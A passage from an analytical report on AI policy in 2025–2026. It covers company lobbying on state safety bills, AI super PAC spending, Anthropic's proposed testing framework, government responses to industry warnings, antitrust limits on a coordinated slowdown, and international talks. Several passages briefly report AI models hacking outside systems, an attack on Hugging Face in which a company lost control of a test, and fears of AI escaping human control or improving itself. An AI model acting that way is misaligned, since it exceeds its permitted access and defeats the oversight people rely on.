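| California's SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI | Prefers a national standard | Companies that follow similar federal or European rules should count as compliant | Became law without compulsory audits |
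| SB 53 | Anthropic | Companies should have to disclose their safety practices | Endorsed the bill | Became law without compulsory audits |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | OpenAI | Welcomed the signed law but wanted a federal one | Its president later helped fund a campaign against the law's co-author | Became law without compulsory audits |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic | Supports transparency laws | Criticised an early version as too broad, then backed the law | Became law without compulsory audits |
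| Federal pre-emption of state laws | OpenAI | One national framework based on the state laws | Asked for relief from state laws | No federal law by August 2026 |
| Federal pre-emption | Anthropic | States should keep their powers unless a federal law is strong | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state laws | Congress dropped the freeze |

OpenAI's early record fits the prediction badly. The licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 comes closest to what Stigler described, because an agency that can refuse a licence can keep a competitor out. But at the same hearing, Altman said he didn't want rules to slow down small startups or open-source projects. OpenAI had also already lobbied to weaken the rules that the EU was drafting. Perrigo obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down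 AI Regulation* (2023). In the paper, OpenAI argued that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Several changes OpenAI wanted later appeared in the draft that the European Parliament approved.

Google and Microsoft also lobbied for lighter duties. They argued that the strictest requirements should fall on companies that use AI for risky purposes, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. If they had got everything they asked for, small businesses would have paid more of the cost of regulation. The lobbying was self-interested, but the large companies were trying to shift a burden onto their customers rather than shut out competitors.

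California's SB 1047 is a better test because it dealt directly with catastrophe. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, and the state could have sued a company over an inadequate plan even if nobody had been hurt. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill without major changes. It wanted to drop the proposed regulator, let companies decide what went into their plans, and make a company liable if a poor plan contributed to an actual catastrophe.

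Most of these changes would have made the bill easier on everyone it covered, including Anthropic, and some would have protected smaller companies in particular. For example, Anthropic wanted a company that adapts someone else's large model to count as the developer of a new one only if it spent at least $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater. The bill would also have required uniform prices for computing and AI models, which might have helped small developers buy computing on the same terms as large ones. Anthropic's request to delete this section fits the capture explanation better, though Anthropic said the section had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and could have unintended effects on the market.

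After legislators accepted many of the changes, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of California's AI safety bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" and thought the bill would largely exempt smaller ones. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle national security and that companies might leave California. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, as ThePrint reports, while Musk supported the bill.

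Four of the five large developers therefore resisted the bill to some degree, and they disagreed on what should replace it. Newsom vetoed it that September, partly on the grounds that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

The laws that followed required much less. SB 53 requires the biggest companies to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 15 days. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, while large business and technology groups opposed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research centre's comparison of nine sets of rules, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that matched existing industry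 practice became law. Legislators dropped compulsory outside audits from SB 53 and, after fierce opposition, from the RAISE Act. Later bills also omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

The industry has clearly had influence, but it has mostly used it to make rules lighter. Anthropic is a partial exception because it backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits.

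Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones. In a June 2025 *New York Times* essay, Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws and called for national transparency rules instead (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress copy the main state safety laws into federal law and then stop the states from regulating the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could override the state laws quickly, while the tests meant to replace them would take years to develop. In the meantime, both OpenAI and its competitors would face weaker rules than they do now.

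By August Congress had not settled the matter. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced on 23 July, would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting but leave the states other powers, such as protecting children.

### Where the political money went

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, have fought over AI regulation since 2025. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received much of its support from Anthropic and its staff.

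The amounts depend on which groups and periods one counts. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's federal filings show $50.1 million raised in 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. On the other side, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the Public First committees, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million of that.

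In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million (Anthropic, 2026). It barred the use of either gift to influence the election of any candidate. Money for public education still lets a group spend more of its other donations on campaigns, which weakens the restriction. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

In a Democratic primary in New York in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and most of the Republicans either side backed in close races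 lost. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

If safety laws mainly protected OpenAI from competitors, Brockman's donations to fight them would work against his own stake of almost $30 billion. It is more likely that he expects these laws to hurt OpenAI more than its competitors, or that he simply dislikes regulation. But he made the donations personally, and a weak national law that overrode strict state ones could still suit a large company very well.

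Andreessen and Horowitz fit the capture explanation better, as the people who would lose from capture. Their firm invests in many young companies, so if they believe that Anthropic wants to shut those companies out, they have good reason to spend money on stopping it. Anthropic's spending is consistent with capture, but just as consistent with believing what it says about the danger. The donations show which policies each donor wants, but little about why.

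### Who would have to comply

Amodei's June 2026 plan for compulsory testing came with a detailed proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The proposal would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Rule or proposal | Developers or models covered | Power to stop a model before it does harm |
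|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million | Yes, through a court order |
| SB 53, in force | Main duties for companies with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | No |
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties for models above 10²⁵ operations and others that officials designate | Yes, officials can order a withdrawal |
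| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Threshold not defined | No |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ operations, plus the revenue or spending test | Yes, with several options for limiting the power |

Anthropic's proposed computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the second test exempts nearly every small company, so the rule would not shut those companies out. A university or a startup with 50 employees could train a very large model and still have no duties under the proposal. Khan estimates that there are about five frontier developers.

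The rule would affect companies trying to become large. Suppose again that compliance costs $25 million a year. A company earning $490 million from AI and spending less than $1 billion on research would pay nothing. Once its revenue passed $500 million, it would spend about 5% of that revenue on compliance, roughly a hundred times the share Anthropic would spend. A young company with no revenue but a billion-dollar research budget would be covered from the start. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint, calling its audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" at the point where a startup tries to join the frontier.

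The cost is hard to predict because the industry that would do the testing barely exists. Besides paying for outside evaluation and security, covered developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and test their own defences. Delays might cost more than the paperwork, because if there were only a few qualified evaluators, a newcomer could wait for months with no older products to sell.

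The rule would also cost the least for companies that already do what it requires. Anthropic publishes risk reports and now has evaluators in its offices, while xAI has released a major model without a safety report. Requiring xAI to catch up would remove an advantage it gets from spending less on safety. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It would benefit Anthropic, but xAI is one of the richest companies in the world, and outside experts have long asked for the practice it would have to adopt.

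Anthropic would also be taking a risk. A few months after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, it proposed a framework that would let the government block its models. A company that hopes to capture a regulator usually expects it to be friendly, and Anthropic had little reason to expect that. Its framework includes safeguards against political favouritism, such as making the agency go to court before it can punish anyone. CSIS reports that on 12 June, two days after the framework appeared, the government barred people who aren't US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models.

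### Open-weight models

The central test in Anthropic's framework would be harder for open-weight models to pass, although the framework's scope does not single them out. An agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards and use it unobserved. So a model might pass if its developer kept control of it but fail if the developer released its weights.

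The framework would also let the agency restrict access to a model after release. A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Regulators would have to identify a dangerous open-weight model before its release, so they would probably be stricter with it.

If the best open-weight models failed the test, businesses that now use them for free would have to pay a company such as Anthropic or settle for something weaker. LeCun and Ng are right to worry about this effect on competition. But if an open-weight model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the fact that it can't be recalled is a good reason to treat it differently. The rule's fairness therefore depends on how dangerous the models are. The revenue and spending test would also exempt most open-weight developers for now.

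That exemption may not last. Anthropic expects the computing power needed to train a dangerous model to fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may then make more sense. Exempting small developers protects competition but misses dangerous models trained cheaply, a problem Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. But if the rule covers every dangerous model, it will eventually reach small developers, who can least afford to comply.

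Other policies that Anthropic supports would hurt particular competitors much more directly. It wants tighter controls on the export of advanced chips and action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both would hold back Chinese companies, including some that publish their models' weights. Anthropic argues that democracies should stay ahead of China. Many people who own no AI shares agree, but these measures come closer to shutting out rivals than anything else Anthropic has asked for.

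### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two groups could support the same law for different reasons. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the ban because it gave them a day without legal competition. Neither the Baptists' sincerity nor the bootleggers' profit settled whether the ban was a good idea. Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay, casting chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers.

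The comparison is useful, but with AI the same person can play both roles. Amodei may believe that untested models could kill millions of people and also know that Anthropic would find the tests easier than its competitors. Any profit to Anthropic would not make the tests less necessary, just as manufacturers' profits don't make airbags less necessary.

American aviation shows that whether regulation shuts out rivals depends largely on what the regulator does. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had kept new airlines out, but left the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates safety, in place. New airlines still have to meet expensive safety rules, but nobody can refuse them just because there are enough airlines already. Amodei says he wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration. The licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have resembled either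 body, depending on the grounds on which it could refuse a licence.

We can therefore learn more from a proposal's details than from its author's motives. Anthropic suggests that companies or the government could pay into a common fund for evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is judging. If each company paid in proportion to its revenue, a newcomer crossing the threshold would owe very little and the largest developers would pay nearly all the bill.

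## What have governments done in response to the warnings of 2026?

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call to slow down, reporters asked President Trump at his golf course in Ireland whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. Trump said that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

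The Trump administration had already started asking to see models before their release. In early June, an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In August, the government set up a voluntary security review, though its details remained unclear. Both steps came before the September warnings, so neither can have been a response to them.

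### The White House

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

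Basu ties the accord to a series of AI safety failures. The executives' statements probably influenced it too, since 17 days earlier Amodei and Altman had promised to admit outside evaluators. But the White House adopted the part of their proposals that companies could carry out on their own and left out the slowdown. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

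On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which was awkward for supporters of self-policing. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

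Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Curi (2026) says in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". It had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

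### Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders suggested banning superintelligence on 3 September, as Walker (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That was five days before Coxon resigned and nine days before Amodei's essay, so neither could have prompted it. In mid-September he hosted an expert briefing for his colleagues. He also attended an AI conference alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

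On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill. Cappelletti (2026) explains in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

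The definition would be hard to apply. Models already exceed most people at many intellectual tasks and fall short at others, so officials would have to decide how many abilities are enough to meet it. They would also need a test for the ability to disempower humanity, and evaluators have not agreed on one. On the day of the accord, Trump complicated the terminology by ordering federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and he asked Congress to write the new term into law. If Congress agreed, the government would use the same term for the systems Sanders wants to ban and for ordinary AI such as spam filters.

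Staff at AI companies helped Sanders make the case for his bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their employers want much milder measures. Amodei, the industry's best-known voice of concern about AI, opposes the bill and has called stopping AI infeasible and undesirable.

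Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that no federal law on AI had passed by 30 October.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced development | Unveiled on 23 September; not law by 30 October |
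| Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | Pay for a public fund with a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies | Introduced in June; not law by 30 October |
| FRONTIER Act | Override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Introduced on 23 July; not law by 30 October |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

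Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, began investigating OpenAI in the week Coxon resigned, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face. He called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" and complained that it had given outside investigators too little information (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also promised to examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", and his letter cited the latest warnings from inside the industry. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report.

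Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the attack in separate inquiries, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). The attack would probably have brought an inquiry even if Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing. Their posts let Hawley go beyond how one company had lost control of one test and ask, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

### The midterm elections

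Candidates in the November elections had more familiar reasons than the risk of extinction to talk about AI. In September CNN's polling analyst, Harry Enten, advised Republicans to distance themselves from Trump on AI, citing voters' opposition to local data centres and their fear of losing jobs. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026), which hardly mentions extinction, reports that some Republican candidates had already changed their position on data centres in their districts.

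Wilkins's *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (2026) goes too far in arguing that neither party was willing to use the public's distrust of AI companies. Cappelletti describes possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 rushing to publish AI plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced one on 22 September, and California's Gavin Newsom had just signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had compulsory safeguards and testing.

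Most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in close races lost. These losses are very weak evidence of what voters thought of the warnings, because voters had many other concerns, including a war and rising interest rates.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies intended.

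A company may delay a model for six months on its own, but an agreement among competitors to delay could count as a limit on output, which is usually illegal per se. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes this as a key barrier to coordinating a pause. It cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, because sports teams must agree on some things to play at all, but it still struck down the limits. AI companies would find it hard to make the same argument, since they can sell models without agreeing on anything.

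A good motive may not protect them either. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Court, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger, and Amodei says something very similar about the AI race.

The race model shows why an agreement between AI companies to slow down raises legal suspicion. The model's two companies gain by slowing down together, as members of a price-fixing cartel gain by raising prices together at their customers' expense. A slowdown might make the companies and everyone else safer, or it might only save the companies money on research while they charge the same for subscriptions. A court can't tell which from the agreement alone.

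Amodei foresaw the problem in his September essay, which said the government should mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three competitors were already working together.

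Both men may be right, because "safety work" covers different activities. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models is much less risky than agreeing on how fast to improve models. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the argument about a waiver suggests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries more that fear of an investigation will deter even joint testing and other cooperation that clearly benefits the public.

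By October the companies were apparently asking for much more than permission to hold certain conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse", though they offer their own way to structure safety talks.

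The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether companies needed special protection to slow down together, and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on 17 November. Most oppose a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another cites the engineers' case and doubts that antitrust agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, because they have no expertise in it and other social goals would soon follow. A third thinks the major developers have shown that they lack the right incentives, and would rather the government regulate them in advance. At least one is open to an exemption.

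Several of the experts suggest a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter would be quicker to get than a new law and easier to withdraw if the companies abused it. But it only states the department's intentions and doesn't stop customers from suing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. They accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable.

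The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public statements by the companies' own people. According to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They trace its start to the employees' statement of July, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories meant this as a reason for government help, but the plaintiffs cite it as evidence that the companies knew competition was keeping them from slowing down and wanted to escape it.

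The damages could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month. They would lose $240 million over a year, and could claim $720 million because antitrust law triples damages.

The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Companies don't break the law by independently doing the same thing, and "Dario is right" is weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing new models. The endorsements named no date or limit, which makes them weak evidence of the companies' sincerity but also helps the companies in court.

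The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for rules or an exemption. The law protects such lobbying, even when competitors do it together. The plaintiffs don't dismiss the danger either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, uses the executives' warning to argue against their remedy, saying AI "could kill us all" if society leaves safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies.

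This gives executives a reason to be more careful about endorsing one another's plans. It also slightly strengthens the evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, since he published his essay knowing it raised an antitrust problem.

### Did the warnings help the case for rules?

Trump and his FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, both distrusted the executives, but for opposite reasons. Trump spoke of a "conspiracy" and asked why they would want regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Ferguson thought regulation would protect them. On 15 September he said that companies seeking both new rules and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson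 was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The two men can't both be right about the same rules, although harsh rules might ruin the companies and mild ones might protect them.

Ferguson's argument is the capture explanation, and the request for an exemption made it more persuasive. A company that asks only for strict rules can say it will bear the cost like everyone else, but one that also asks for permission to coordinate with its main competitors is asking for something cartels want too.

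Hawley cited the warnings as a reason to investigate OpenAI. He also told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. These positions are consistent, since someone who believes that a company is building something deadly has good reason to watch it closely and little reason to give it more freedom.

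Sanders drew a similar conclusion from the left. He agreed that AI could escape human control, but he wanted a government department to decide what companies could build. It is hard to argue that the employees who endorsed his bill were seeking an advantage for their employers, because they supported banning what those employers are trying to make.

The warnings strengthened the case for supervising the companies more than the case for giving them the help they wanted. This effect is hard to separate from that of the attack on Hugging Face, which gave legislators something to investigate. By the end of October, the warnings had not led to a binding federal rule.

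### China and Britain

Sanders thinks the United States would have to negotiate with China to avoid the most dangerous AI, as Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI twice that autumn. After their September meeting, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

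They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, while according to China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump gave no details, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether the guardrails would limit the pace of development or how the countries would check on each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

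These talks fall well short of the verified agreements that Amodei proposed in September, though a channel for incidents could be useful if agents from one country attacked computers in the other. The two governments also had reasons to talk that did not depend on executives' warnings about extinction. They were competing for dominance in AI, and each had to worry about the other's weapons.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used language closer to the companies'. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction, the recursive self-improvement that Amodei and the July signatories had warned about. His office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies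 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The speech places no obligations on other countries or on AI companies in Britain. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so either could block or weaken the compact.
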